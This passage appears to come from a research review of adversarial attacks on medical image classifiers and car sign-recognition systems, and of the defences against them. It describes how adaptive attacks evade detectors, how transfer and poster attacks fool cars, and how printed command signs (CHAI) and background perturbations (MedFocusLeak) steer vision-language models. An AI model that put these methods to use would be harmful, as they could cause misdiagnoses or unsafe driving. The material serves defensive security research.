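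*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes two explanations from earlier work. One is that the two goals conflict mathematically for some kinds of data, so no classifier can be best at both. The other is that networks rely on faint patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse.

Mouton and colleagues tested the second explanation on medical images, using a method from earlier work on photographs. They used PGD to push each training image towards a randomly chosen wrong label, then gave the image that label. The relabelled images would all look mislabelled to a radiologist. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels. It scored 59% on tissue images and 82% on pneumonia, compared with 11% and 50% for guessing. Only the faint patterns added by PGD connected the training images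 to their labels, so these patterns must carry real information about the diagnosis. Adversarial training stops a network from using some of this information, which lowers its accuracy.

Blur, noise, altered contrast and compression also disrupt the patterns. On test images with these corruptions, the ordinary retinal model scored 27.7% and the adversarially trained one 60.9%. For tissue, the scores were 24.9% and 45.8%. Only the pneumonia models were an exception to this trend. However, the ordinary models were not trained on such corruptions, and adding some to their training would close part of the gap with less computation than adversarial training.

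### A guarantee from random noise

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new one, g, by taking a vote. It makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most common label:

g(x) = the label c with the highest P( f(x + η) = c )

The noise η is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. A small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and a slight shift can change only a limited share of the votes. Let p_A be a lower bound on the winning label's share and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, give the resulting certificate. No change smaller than R can alter the label, where

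R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R limits the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

If σ = 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and at least 90% of the noisy copies are classified as "healthy" and at most 10% as "diseased", then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. PGD noise with ε = 0.02 on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can reach a total size of 0.02 × √150,528, or about 7.8, which is twelve times the certified radius.

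A larger majority in the vote increases the certified radius only a little. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses typical settings of 10,000 noisy copies per image and a 0.1% risk of a false certificate. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only about 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.6.

The developer can raise σ to get a larger radius, but the classifier then has to work on noisier images. Ordinary classifiers do this badly, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains, so developers first train them on noisy images. Noise at σ = 0.5 would probably hide many of the small lesions a screening model has to find. The method is also slow, which *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls its main weakness. *CalCErt* (2026)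 describes certification work in medicine as having only recently begun, and one of its two examples involves outlining structures in scans rather than diagnosis.

### A certificate for stickers

A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a limit on the total change describes it poorly. PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, covers parts of the image instead of relying on such a limit. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies PatchCleanser to German road signs, and its smaller version of the defence is simple enough to check by hand.

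The image is 32 by 32 pixels, and the attacker may put any pattern in one 5-by-5 square. The defender has 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels, which start at rows and columns 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 and 26. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, at least one mask hides all of it. For example, a patch that starts at column 13 covers columns 13 to 17, and the mask over columns 11 to 19 hides those. In the worst case, the patch starts at column 15 and ends at column 19, the last column of that mask.

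To certify a test image of a 30 sign, the defender runs the classifier 666 times, once with each of the 630 pairs of masks and once with each of the 36 single masks. If every run returns "30", no patch of this size can change the final answer.

The proof follows from how the defence picks its label. It first classifies the image under each of the 36 masks separately. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and adds every other mask in turn. If the differing label stays the same under all of these second masks, the defence returns it. If no differing label does, it returns the majority label.

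Now suppose an attacker adds a patch meant to turn "30" into "80". The defence still returns "30". One mask, M, hides the patch completely, so the masked image is the same as it would be without the patch, and the classifier labels it "30". If all 36 labels agree, they must therefore be "30". If another mask gives "80" and is in the minority, adding M changes the label back to "30", so the defence rejects "80". If "80" is the majority, M is one of the disagreeing masks, and its label stays "30" under every second mask because the defender has already checked all those pairs.

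Using ordinary classifiers with the masking scheme, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of their traffic-sign test images, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs in one of the two tests. A mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so 30, 50 and 80 look the same. After they retrained the classifiers on images covered by random pairs of masks, placed over the centre more than half the time, certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for a small network and 60.0% for a ResNet-50.

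The defence lowered accuracy on clean signs moderately, from 99.2% for the undefended ResNet-50 to 93.7% for the retrained and defended one. Under actual adversarial patches the defended model scored 85.7%, but the team had computed those patches against the undefended model, so an attacker who planned for the masks might lower accuracy further. The certificate guarantees at least 60.0% on these test images, so the defended model's accuracy against the best possible patch is between 60.0% and 85.7%.

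### What the proof leaves out

The patch in these tests covers 2.4% of the image, which is a single square about 12 cm wide if the sign is 75 cm across and fills the picture. One mask can't cover the separate stickers on Eykholt's stop sign or the printed ring that Ji and colleagues ran around the whole edge. Light projected across a sign would also fall outside both kinds of certificate, because it can change many pixels by more than a small budget allows. Saxena's patches were all digital, and the images were already cropped to the sign, so the certificate doesn't cover the detector that has to find the sign first.

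Ordinary changes in lighting can exceed a small perturbation budget. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), standard classifiers for ten common German signs scored only around 50% when the brightness shifted between night and day. Medical images can also change a lot without misleading people. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* uses an image generator to redraw the X-ray instead of adding noise to its pixels. Clinicians' readings stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in a two-label task and 73.8% in a task with several diseases.

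A more basic gap is that a certificate applies to whatever label the classifier gives, right or wrong. Cullen and colleagues point out that a classifier that always returned the same label would earn a certificate on every image. If someone replaces a 30 sign with a real 80 sign, the defended classifier can return a stable "80". An image that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate. Cullen and colleagues also argue that showing certificates to users could help attackers by revealing where not to look, and they warn that today's guarantees may amount to security theatre.

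The masking defence gives a real and useful guarantee about the tested images, but the tester needs the clean version and correct label of each image, and a car on the road has neither. *MRCert* (2026) proposes a masking defence for this problem that can certify the recovered label for an image that already has a patch on it.

### Detectors that work until someone plans for them

Certificates are hard to get, so many medical researchers have tried to detect altered images instead. Early results looked excellent. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019, journal version 2021), Ma, Niu and colleagues attacked classifiers for eye photographs, chest X-rays and skin lesions. PGD brought accuracy below 1% on all three with a budget of 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. They compared this with everyday photographs, where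 attacks often need more than 8/255.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the figure for photographs comes from attacks that aim at one particular label out of many, while an attacker facing a medical classifier with two labels only has to flip the answer. Still, Ma and colleagues found plausible reasons for a real difference, including networks that are far larger than these simple tasks need.

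The same attacks were easy to detect. A classifier's last layers turn each image into a list of numbers, called features. A simple detector trained on these features distinguished altered images from clean ones with an AUROC (the measure used in Finlayson's X-ray results) above 98% in every test. On everyday photographs, similar detectors often scored below 80%. Ma's team found that the noise shifted the medical classifier's attention from the lesion to irrelevant parts of the image, which made the features very unusual.

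Yao, He and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*. They proved that, in a classifier with two labels, every step of a standard attack pushes each last-layer feature in a fixed direction. After many steps, the features end up far outside the normal range. The attack goes further than it needs to because its objective doesn't reward keeping the features close to normal.

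The new attack also rewards features that resemble those of real images with the label the attacker wants, at every layer of the network. For eye photographs, with a budget of 1/256 and PGD as the starting point, it still fooled the classifier 99.5% of the time. One detector's AUC fell from 99.4% to 73.4% and another's from 100% to 4.2%. If limited to flagging 10% of clean images for review, the first detector would have caught 98.6% of the old attacks but only 13.2% of the new ones. An AUC near zero means the detector rates the altered images as more normal than real ones. A detector could in principle flag such images too, but an attacker who knew that could make them score about the same as real images.

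Yao and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the classifier's weights but does not know which detector the hospital uses. Even so, the attacker could get past most detectors by making the attack look normal.

The broadest test of medical defences is by Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*. They rebuilt five published defences and attacked each one twice, first with the attack used in the defence's original paper and then with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Both attacks stayed within the original paper's perturbation budget.

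| Defence | Images | Clean | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature detector | Chest X-rays | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Several networks averaged | Lung CT | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Built-in denoiser | Chest X-rays | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
| Extra layers that respond to distance | Chest X-rays | 84.6% | 50% | 22.9% |
| Adversarial training plus detector | Chest X-rays | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
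| Adversarial training plus detector | Retinal scans | 99% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

The adaptive attacks were fairly simple. Levy and colleagues had trouble computing gradients through the feature detector's formula, so they replaced the formula with plain distance from the centre of the normal features. The resulting images also fooled the real detector. For the group of networks, they computed a noise pattern for each network and averaged the patterns.

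Two of the rebuilt defences replaced the original networks, which had performed poorly even on clean images, so the original versions might have done slightly better or worse. The averaged networks had also been trained adversarially and still fell to 0%. Training on some attacked images is therefore not enough, and how the developer makes them probably matters a great deal. Levy's team concluded that hospitals would do better to secure their computer networks and sign images digitally.

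### Cleaning the image, and gradients that lead nowhere

Input cleaning is meant to remove adversarial noise from an image. Compression is an obvious candidate because it discards fine detail that people don't notice. The compression study by Räber and colleagues used everyday photographs, not medical images, but it shows unusually clearly how such a defence can look strong yet provide no protection.

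One of the researchers' compressors, Hyperprior, seemed to be an almost perfect defence. A classifier given its output correctly labelled 78.7% of clean images and 78.8% of images attacked with white-box PGD at a budget of 4/255. Accuracy fell to 1.0% when the researchers trained a second network to imitate the compressor and computed gradients through that network, while still testing each image on the real compressor.

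Rounding is a simple example of what researchers call gradient masking. If a program rounds every brightness value to the nearest ten, a tiny change to the image usually makes no difference to the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker may still find them another way, such as by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation.

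Warning signs appeared before anyone built the imitation. An attacker who didn't know about the compression brought accuracy down to 48.8%, lower than the better-informed white-box attacker had managed. Raising the budget to 16/255 made almost no difference, although a large enough budget should defeat any defence. Meymani and Razavi-Far check their own defence this way, and its accuracy falls steadily as the budget and the number of steps grow. As a final test, Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers, and the attack did no worse.

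Compressors trained to produce realistic pictures resisted attacks better. They replace discarded detail with plausible texture, which seems to disrupt the noise. The best-studied one scored 62% on clean images and 36% under a 10-step attack at 4/255. With 400 steps it dropped to 19%, compared with 8% for a less realistic setting of the same compressor. It therefore has some robustness, but the 10-step attack made that look almost twice as high. It is also hard to recommend for medicine, because a program that invents plausible texture might add a false lesion or hide a real one.

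The figure for plain JPEG compression fell from 70.3% to 5.2%, so the best medical result in Gerhart and Iyangar's study looks optimistic. They combined adversarial training with JPEG compression and other filters, and report that this blocked 72% of adversarial inputs with a 3% loss of clean accuracy. But they don't report an attack designed to get through the filters.

### How common attacks must be before robustness pays

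Of these defences, adversarial training is the easiest for a hospital to use today, but a classifier trained this way would probably miss more disease in unaltered images. Whether the protection is worth the extra missed disease depends on how many images attackers alter.

Consider a clinic that screens for eye disease, with numbers invented for illustration. The ordinary model finds 90% of diseased patients, but none of those whose images an attacker has altered to hide the disease. The robust model finds 85% of diseased patients normally and 65% under attack. If the attacker alters a share q of the diseased patients' images, the models find

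ordinary: 0.90 · (1 − q)

robust: 0.85 · (1 − q) + 0.65 · q

The two models miss the same number of patients when 0.05 · (1 − q) = 0.65 · q, where q is the share of patients with the disease whose images are altered. This gives q = 0.05 / 0.70, or about 7%. Suppose 500 of the clinic's patients have the disease. If nobody attacks, the robust model misses 25 more of them than the ordinary one. It misses fewer overall only if someone alters the images of at least 36.

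In general, the threshold share of attacked images is a / (a + b), where a is the accuracy lost on ordinary images and b is the accuracy gained on attacked ones. If a were one percentage point instead of five, the threshold would fall to 1.5%. With the balanced accuracies that Mouton's team measured, it would be about 15% for retinal scans and 18% for tissue images, rates of attack that few hospitals could believe they face.

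The calculation treats every missed diagnosis as equally bad and leaves out false alarms. It also leaves out poor image quality, which is far more common than attacks. By the same formula, the gains from Mouton's retinal model would offset its losses if about 24% of scans were as degraded as those in the corruption test, even with no attacker.

An average over all patients also hides where attacks would happen. A dishonest clinic that is paid per procedure might alter a large share of its images, while nearly every other clinic alters none. If an insurer uses a classifier to check claims from such a clinic, the share of altered images it receives could be well above the threshold. A few points of lost accuracy would also do less harm, because the insurer's classifier isn't used to treat patients.

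A hospital could also run both models and send the images on which they disagree to a doctor. An altered image would then get through only if it fooled both models, so patients would get most of the benefit of the robust model without losing the ordinary model's sensitivity. This would take up the doctor's time, because in the example above the models would disagree on at least 5% of unaltered images from diseased patients, and probably on many more from healthy patients.

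## Attacks built on a substitute model

An outsider often has no copy of the target's weights and no way to submit images and see its outputs. This attacker has to craft the attack on a substitute model and transfer it to the target, with no feedback before the real attempt. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, consider such transfer attacks the most realistic threat to medical image software. Wang and colleagues chose them for their tests on cars because manufacturers keep their sign-recognition systems closed and nobody has found a general way to reverse-engineer them.

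### Why an attack carries over

In the linear example used earlier to explain white-box attacks, noise with ε = 0.02 raised a disease score by 3, from −1.5 to +1.5, because the attacker knew the sign of all 150,528 weights. Suppose the attacker has only a substitute. Its weights are about as large as the target's, but they have the same sign for only a share s of the inputs. Where the signs agree, the noise pushes the target's score up. Everywhere else it pushes the score down. The total shift is

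3 · (2s − 1)

If the two models are unrelated, s is 0.5 and the noise has no effect. At s = 0.75 the score rises by 1.5 to zero, which corresponds to a 50% probability of disease. At s = 0.6 it rises by only 0.6, and the probability goes from 18% to 29%. The attacker could still reach zero by raising ε to 0.05, but the noise would be two and a half times as strong and easier to see. A transfer attack therefore needs a similar substitute or stronger noise, and often both.

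Researchers describe the same idea in deep networks using decision boundaries, because these networks don't have one fixed weight per pixel. A decision boundary is a surface in the space of possible images where a model's label changes. Tramèr and colleagues, cited by Bortsova and colleagues, found that the boundaries of different models are on average closer to each other than to the images. An attack that pushes an image across one model's boundary will therefore often push it across another's.

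### What makes a medical substitute similar

Bortsova and colleagues measured how much each kind of similarity helps the attacker. They trained classifiers to find diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, 14 kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays, and spreading cancer in images of lymph-node tissue. The classifiers used two standard architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. They pretrained some networks on ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs, and started the others from random weights.

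The table gives the target's AUROC, averaged over the one-step attack and PGD. A value below 0.5 means the attack has begun to reverse the ranking of healthy and diseased images. In these tests, the target and the substitute were trained on the same images.

| Target and substitute | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
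| Both pretrained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different architectures | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Pretrained target, random-start substitute, same architecture | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Random-start target, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both random-start, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both random-start, different architectures | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

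For eye photographs, the success of an attack depended most on whether the substitute and target had both been pretrained on ImageNet. When both were pretrained, the target ranked practically every diseased eye below every healthy one. When the substitute had instead started from random weights, the pretrained target kept an AUROC of 0.80. This probably explains why Finlayson's black-box noise worked almost perfectly on eye photographs, since its substitute and target had the same architecture, pretraining and data.

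Identical starting weights can't be the whole reason, because two different architectures don't share them and the attack still reduced the AUROC to 0.24. Bortsova and colleagues think that pretrained networks also keep some of the features they learned from everyday photographs. The tissue results fit this explanation. Pretraining didn't improve accuracy on tissue, which suggests that the networks kept few of these features, and the attack transferred better between randomly initialized networks than between pretrained ones. However, a pattern across only three tasks is weak evidence.

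The team then tested attackers who had data from different patients. They split each collection in two and trained randomly initialized target models on one half and substitutes on the other. When the target and substitute had the same architecture, the AUROC under attack rose from 0.44 to 0.56 for eye images, from 0.48 to 0.56 for X-rays and from 0.41 to 0.67 for tissue images. When the attacker's set of eye images was halved again, the AUROC rose to 0.75. Both halves came from the same collection, so data from a hospital with its own scanners and patients might differ more from the attacker's.

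Private data gave much less protection to pretrained models. The team trained some targets on about 3,900 eye photographs, a tenth of the first half, and attacked them with substitutes trained on the other half. A pretrained target's score fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the substitute had the same architecture and to 0.45 when it had a different one. A random-start target's score fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, but a classifier that scores 0.61 on clean images is of little use, and hospitals with small private collections are the ones that most need pretraining.

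Larger perturbations carried over better, as the linear example suggests. For eye photographs and random-start networks, PGD lowered the AUROC to 0.72 at ε = 0.01, 0.56 at 0.02 and 0.35 at 0.05. The brightness scale runs from −1 to 1, so 0.02 is about 2.5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The cruder one-step attack lowered the AUROC further, to 0.44 at ε = 0.02, perhaps because PGD fits its noise more closely to the substitute. When the team shuffled the same noise at random across the image, it hardly affected the AUROC at this strength, so the damage came from the noise's pattern.

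The researchers set the noise strength at 0.02 because stronger noise became noticeable, and on X-rays even 0.02 was faintly visible. Ma, Niu and colleagues had concluded from white-box tests that medical classifiers are easier to attack than classifiers of everyday photographs. In the substitute-model tests, the noise often became visible before it had its full effect, so medical classifiers may not be easy targets for an attacker without access to the model. The researchers judged visibility by eye and with a similarity formula, and they say a blinded study with medical experts would be better.

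### Attacks on medical vision-language models

Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, tried MedFocusLeak, a transfer attack on vision-language models. Their substitutes were four versions of CLIP, a family of public networks that turn images and text into comparable lists of numbers. First, a language model writes a false but plausible diagnosis. A segmentation program then marks the region a doctor would examine, and the attack changes only the background outside it, in up to ten square patches. It adjusts the patches so that the substitutes' numbers for the scan move towards those for the false diagnosis. A further term in the loss draws the model's attention away from the diseased area.

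The team used 1,000 medical images and six target models, including two closed commercial ones, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one example, a model described a brain scan with a possible tumour as completely normal. A language model judged the results, giving high marks when the diagnosis had changed but the type of scan was still correct. The average mark, on a scale up to 1, was 0.79 for InternVL, an open general model, 0.68 for the medical model BioMedLlama-Vision and about 0.46 for Gemini. Because these marks are an AI judge's ratings, 0.46 does not mean that 46% of patients would be misdiagnosed. Still, the results are evidence that noise computed on small public networks can affect a much larger model whose weights are private.

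The perturbation budget was 16/255, about six times the strength at which Bortsova's team could already see the noise on X-rays. At 4/255, Gemini's score fell to 0.33. Doctors are less likely to look straight at noise that is kept in the background, and three medical interns rated the images as better preserved than those from two rival attacks. Their ratings are a weaker test than asking radiologists to find altered scans during routine work.

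Simple cleaning of the input images, such as adding random noise or passing them through a compression network, weakened the attack more than might be expected. The attack's score fell from 0.75 to about 0.51 on another open model, QwenVL, and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on BioMedLlama-Vision. An attacker who planned for the cleaning might recover some of this loss. Ghosh and colleagues also expect the attack to do worse on tissue slides, because they have little background. Cropping other scans tightly might therefore help, but it could remove something a doctor would want to see.

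### Thirty tests on four cars

Six earlier papers had used printed patterns to hide or fake road signs in the physical world, but only two had tested commercially available cars, and each tested only one car model. Wang and colleagues tested four car models, using the three hiding attacks that their inventors had shown to work outdoors across different detection models. One is the detector version of Eykholt's method. The others come from *Seeing isn't Believing* by Zhao and colleagues (2019) and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* by Jia and colleagues (2022).

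Nobody had released code for these attacks, so the team rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. On the original models, two of the rebuilt attacks came within 3 percentage points of their published success rates, and Zhao's attack exceeded its published rate by 24 points. Flaws in the rebuilt attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the later results.

The team computed each attack on two substitute models: YOLO v5, which finds and names objects in one pass, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. The four cars were 2023 and 2024 models from best-selling brands in the American market. One reads only stop signs, two read only speed limits, and one, which the paper calls C2, reads both. The team tested six attack patterns against each of these five functions and drove each of the 30 combinations three times.

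All the cars recognized the unaltered signs in every run. Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) hid a sign. Eykholt's attack computed on Faster R-CNN and Zhao's computed on YOLO v5 each hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The other 28 combinations failed every time. The original papers had reported transfer rates averaging 51.6%.

Those published rates were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. Jia's attack had the highest rate, 89.8%, but fooled none of the four cars. Jia and colleagues had reported success against another car, which they did not name. Eykholt's attack was one of the two that worked, even though it had the lowest rate, 18.9%.

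The average of 6.67% understates the risk to C2. Two of the six patterns reliably hid stop signs from it, though their makers used freely available models and knew nothing about the car's software. The other four functions resisted all six patterns.

With only three runs per combination, a pattern that hides a sign on 37% of approaches has a 5% chance of working all three times, and one that hides it on 63% has a 5% chance of failing all three times. But the failures as a whole can't be mostly bad luck. If the 28 unsuccessful patterns had shared a success rate of just 3.5%, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one success in their 84 runs.

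The team also tested in a narrow range of conditions, driving at 5 mph on sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 pm. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. The true share is probably much smaller, because the estimate counts all the sales of five brands and the team tested only one model from each of four.

The low speed may also have made the signs harder to hide, because a slow car has many more chances to detect and store them. A car at 5 mph takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, while a car at 30 mph takes less than 4.

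### How a car's memory changes the odds

Suppose that a car which remembers signs has n moments at which it could detect one, and that an attack succeeds at each moment with probability p, independently of the others. A hiding attack has to succeed every time and an appearing attack only once, so

hiding works with probability pⁿ

appearing works with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.9 and n = 10, the hiding attack works on 35% of approaches and the appearing attack on almost 100%. With p = 0.5 and n = 5, the figures are 3% and 97%. For equal p, the appearing attack is never harder than the hiding attack, because an attack that succeeds at every moment also succeeds at least once.

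Wang and colleagues turned this into a measure that researchers can calculate without a car. They divide the approach into k stretches of road and record the share of frames, f, in which the attack hides the sign in each stretch. Let d be the distance from which the detector can normally read the sign, v the car's speed and t the time it needs to commit a sign to memory. There are then d/(vt) moments that matter, and the estimated success rate of a hiding attack is

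(f₁ · f₂ · … · fₖ)^( d / (k·v·t) )

With white-box access to its target, Eykholt's attack hid a stop sign in every frame between 25 and 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The average over six distance ranges was 56.8%, and the product of the six shares was 0.0065. For a car at 30 mph that needs a full second to memorize a sign, that product is raised to the power 0.37, which gives a success rate of about 15%. If the car needs half a second, the rate drops to about 2%. Outsiders don't know how long a real car needs, so the team averaged over times from 0.05 to 1 second and three speeds, which gave 6.6%.

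The next table shows how the correction affects transfer attacks. The two columns on the right are averages over six research detectors that were not used to compute the attacks.

| Hiding attack | Transfer rate in its own paper | Successes on cars | Frames with sign hidden | Rate allowing for memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao's | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 38.9% | 12.4% |
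| Jia's | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 35.7% | 11.0% |
| Average | 51.6% | 2 of 30 | 39.1% | 12.6% |

The corrected average is much closer to the result on real cars, and Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason the attacks failed, but their own tests give some reason to doubt this. All six patterns failed on the one car that dropped a sign from memory within 20 seconds, and the two successes were on C2, which still had a stop sign in memory after a minute. On these four cars, the attacks probably failed more because the patterns didn't carry over to the detector than because of memory.

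The independence assumption is also doubtful, since a car's camera records the same stickers in the same light from one moment to the next. If an attack works either at all ten moments or at none, one with a 90% success rate hides the sign 90% of the time, not 35%. Every combination in the car tests gave the same result three times in a row, which looks more like this all-or-nothing pattern than like independent attempts.

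Despite both objections, it is still harder to hide a sign from a car that acts on a single detection, and easier to make it detect a sign that isn't there. Zhao and colleagues proposed both hiding and appearing attacks, and the hiding attack looked stronger when measured frame by frame. After accounting for the car's memory of earlier detections, the transferred hiding attack worked 12.4% of the time and the appearing attack 64.2%. Refining the design also matters less for an appearing attack. One of Zhao's refinements raised the share of successful frames from under 70% to over 80%, but raised the rate that accounts for memory only from 98.2% to 100%.

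### Signs that are not there

The strongest published result against cars on sale comes from DiffSign, an appearing attack described in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Two of the researchers had also worked on the four-car tests. DiffSign uses Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. The description keeps some features of a real sign but replaces those that people rely on, for instance putting a painted ghost in place of the word "STOP". The attack then adjusts the picture until a substitute detector, again YOLO v5, recognises it as a sign. The printed poster is 60 centimetres across and looks like graffiti or a logo.

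In outdoor tests on a sunny day, the stop-sign poster fooled six other detectors in 90% of frames on average, with a low of 64%. Zhao's older appearing attack overfitted its substitute model. In a digital comparison, it succeeded 98.6% of the time on that model but less than 7% of the time on six of the seven others.

Ma and colleagues write that it is not well understood why their posters also fool other detectors, but one of their experiments suggests a reason. When they left out the word "STOP", the detector still reported a stop sign in 82% of images, though only 19% of people still saw one. Leaving out the shape or the colour weakened the attack more. Detectors of every design learn from pictures of red octagons, so a poster that exploits shape and colour doesn't depend much on the peculiarities of one network.

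They then drove two cars from leading brands past the posters, ten times for each scenario, on a sunny afternoon. One poster imitated a speed limit of 5 km/h and another a "children crossing" sign. Between runs they moved each car away to clear its memory. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs.

This is consistent with the 6.67% from the earlier tests because the two studies used different attacks with opposite goals, and memory helps the attacker in one and the defender in the other. Even at night, when the stop-sign poster fooled the substitute in only 47.8% of frames, five independent moments would give a 96% chance of success. The team acknowledges that its sample was small, with two cars and two types of sign tested in good daylight.

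The test on real cars recorded only what they displayed, so it doesn't show that they would have braked. In a separate simulation, a self-driving car stopped for the stop-sign poster in all ten runs. An attacker could also put up an ordinary copy of a speed-limit sign, which any working sign reader ought to recognize. Compared with that, the poster adds only a partial disguise. Of 121 survey participants, 21% thought the picture contained a real stop sign, and only 41% thought it was something they might see in daily life.

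### Printed commands for driving models

Researchers are also building driving systems around vision-language models, which can read any text in view. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested such models with signs that carried plain commands. A language model generates short phrases for the signs, using failed ones as feedback, and a search program then tunes the signs' colours.

Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the target model and knows the instructions its developer gave it, which is more access than a pure transfer attacker has. They use "transferability" to mean that a sign works in new scenes. They designed signs for each model separately, so their results don't show that a sign made with one model would work on another.

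One target was DriveLM, a research system that asks a vision-language model a chain of questions about six camera images and then chooses an action. With GPT-4o as the model, the signs produced the attacker's chosen action in 81.9% of tests on new street scenes, compared with 2.1% without a sign. With the smaller open model InternVL, they did so in 51.3% of tests, but InternVL gave the same wrong answer 33.1% of the time without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points.

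The team also printed signs and photographed them from a small robot car with another robot blocking its way. GPT-4o's answer was to proceed in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with the sign beside it, against 4.3% with no sign. One answer mentioned a possible collision but then interpreted the words "PROCEED ONWARD" as a suggestion that moving forward was safe. The headline of The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* goes further than this evidence, which comes from street photographs, simulations and a laboratory robot rather than a commercially available car.

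Well-chosen words in plain colours were enough for the attack to work 66% of the time in one set of DriveLM tests with GPT-4o, and adding the best colours raised this to 84%. Computed patterns did badly by comparison. In a drone-landing task, a white-box patch covering 5.5% of the image fooled another vision-language model only 10% of the time, and one covering 64% fooled it 40% of the time. Bystanders can notice a readable command more easily, though signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked.

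### Making the target harder to imitate

Bortsova and colleagues advise developers of medical systems to first ask whether users have a reason to manipulate the output and could alter the input without being caught. If so, they recommend making the model harder to imitate, in addition to using the defences described earlier. Developers could train on private data, use custom architectures, and skip pretraining where accuracy allows. They should also publish how they tested the system but disclose little about its architecture, starting weights and training data.

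None of these measures stops an employee who knows the design, but private data is the most attractive because many developers already have it. The experiments suggest that it works best for models that don't share a pretrained starting point with the attacker's. Giving up pretraining lowered the eye classifier's AUROC by 0.08 when it had plenty of images and by 0.27 when it had few, which is a large loss to accept for protection against an attack that may never come. Keeping pretraining secret is easy but gives weak protection, because pretraining on ImageNet is so common that an attacker who assumes it will often be right.

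A target is harder to attack if its architecture differs from the substitute's, but two models with different designs can still share most of their parts. Ji and colleagues found that their sign stickers transferred among three standard networks at rates of up to 74%, but much less well to a fourth with a different design. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a study of models that drive directly from camera images, a patch computed on one model worked on two others with different control layers, one of which had been trained further. The study reports success close to that of an attacker who had the target's weights. All the models in the study used the same type of image network, ResNet-34, so an old patch may remain effective after a software update that keeps this part.

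Differences between manufacturers already limit the damage an attack can do on the road. No pattern in the four-car tests fooled more than one car. But cars of the same model running the same software are identical, so a pattern that fools one should fool the others.

### Memory and map checks

A manufacturer can adjust how many detections a car needs before it stores a sign, but a change that helps against one type of attack makes the other easier. Over ten independent moments, if one detection is enough, a hiding attack with p = 0.9 works 35% of the time, and a weak appearing attack with p = 0.1 works 65% of the time. If the car needs three detections, the appearing attack drops to 7%, but the hiding attack rises to 93%. Stop signs and speed limits could have different thresholds, since missing a stop sign is usually worse than stopping for one that isn't there, though the opposite may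 be true on a fast road.

Wang and colleagues point out that when an attack makes a car read one sign as another, the distance at which it has to work depends on which reading the car keeps. If the first reading stays in memory, the attack has to work from far away, but if a later reading replaces it, an attack on a speed-limit sign has to work close up.

A map gives the car evidence that a sticker can't change. If the map lists a stop sign at a junction, the car can warn the driver or slow down even if the camera misses the sign. The map can also show that a reading of 5 km/h on a motorway is probably wrong. For 12 of the 13 sign-reading brands, Wang and colleagues found no evidence in public documents that the car combines its camera with any other source. Maps also don't explain why the attacks failed in their tests, which used temporary signs on a rooftop car park that no map would have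 listed.

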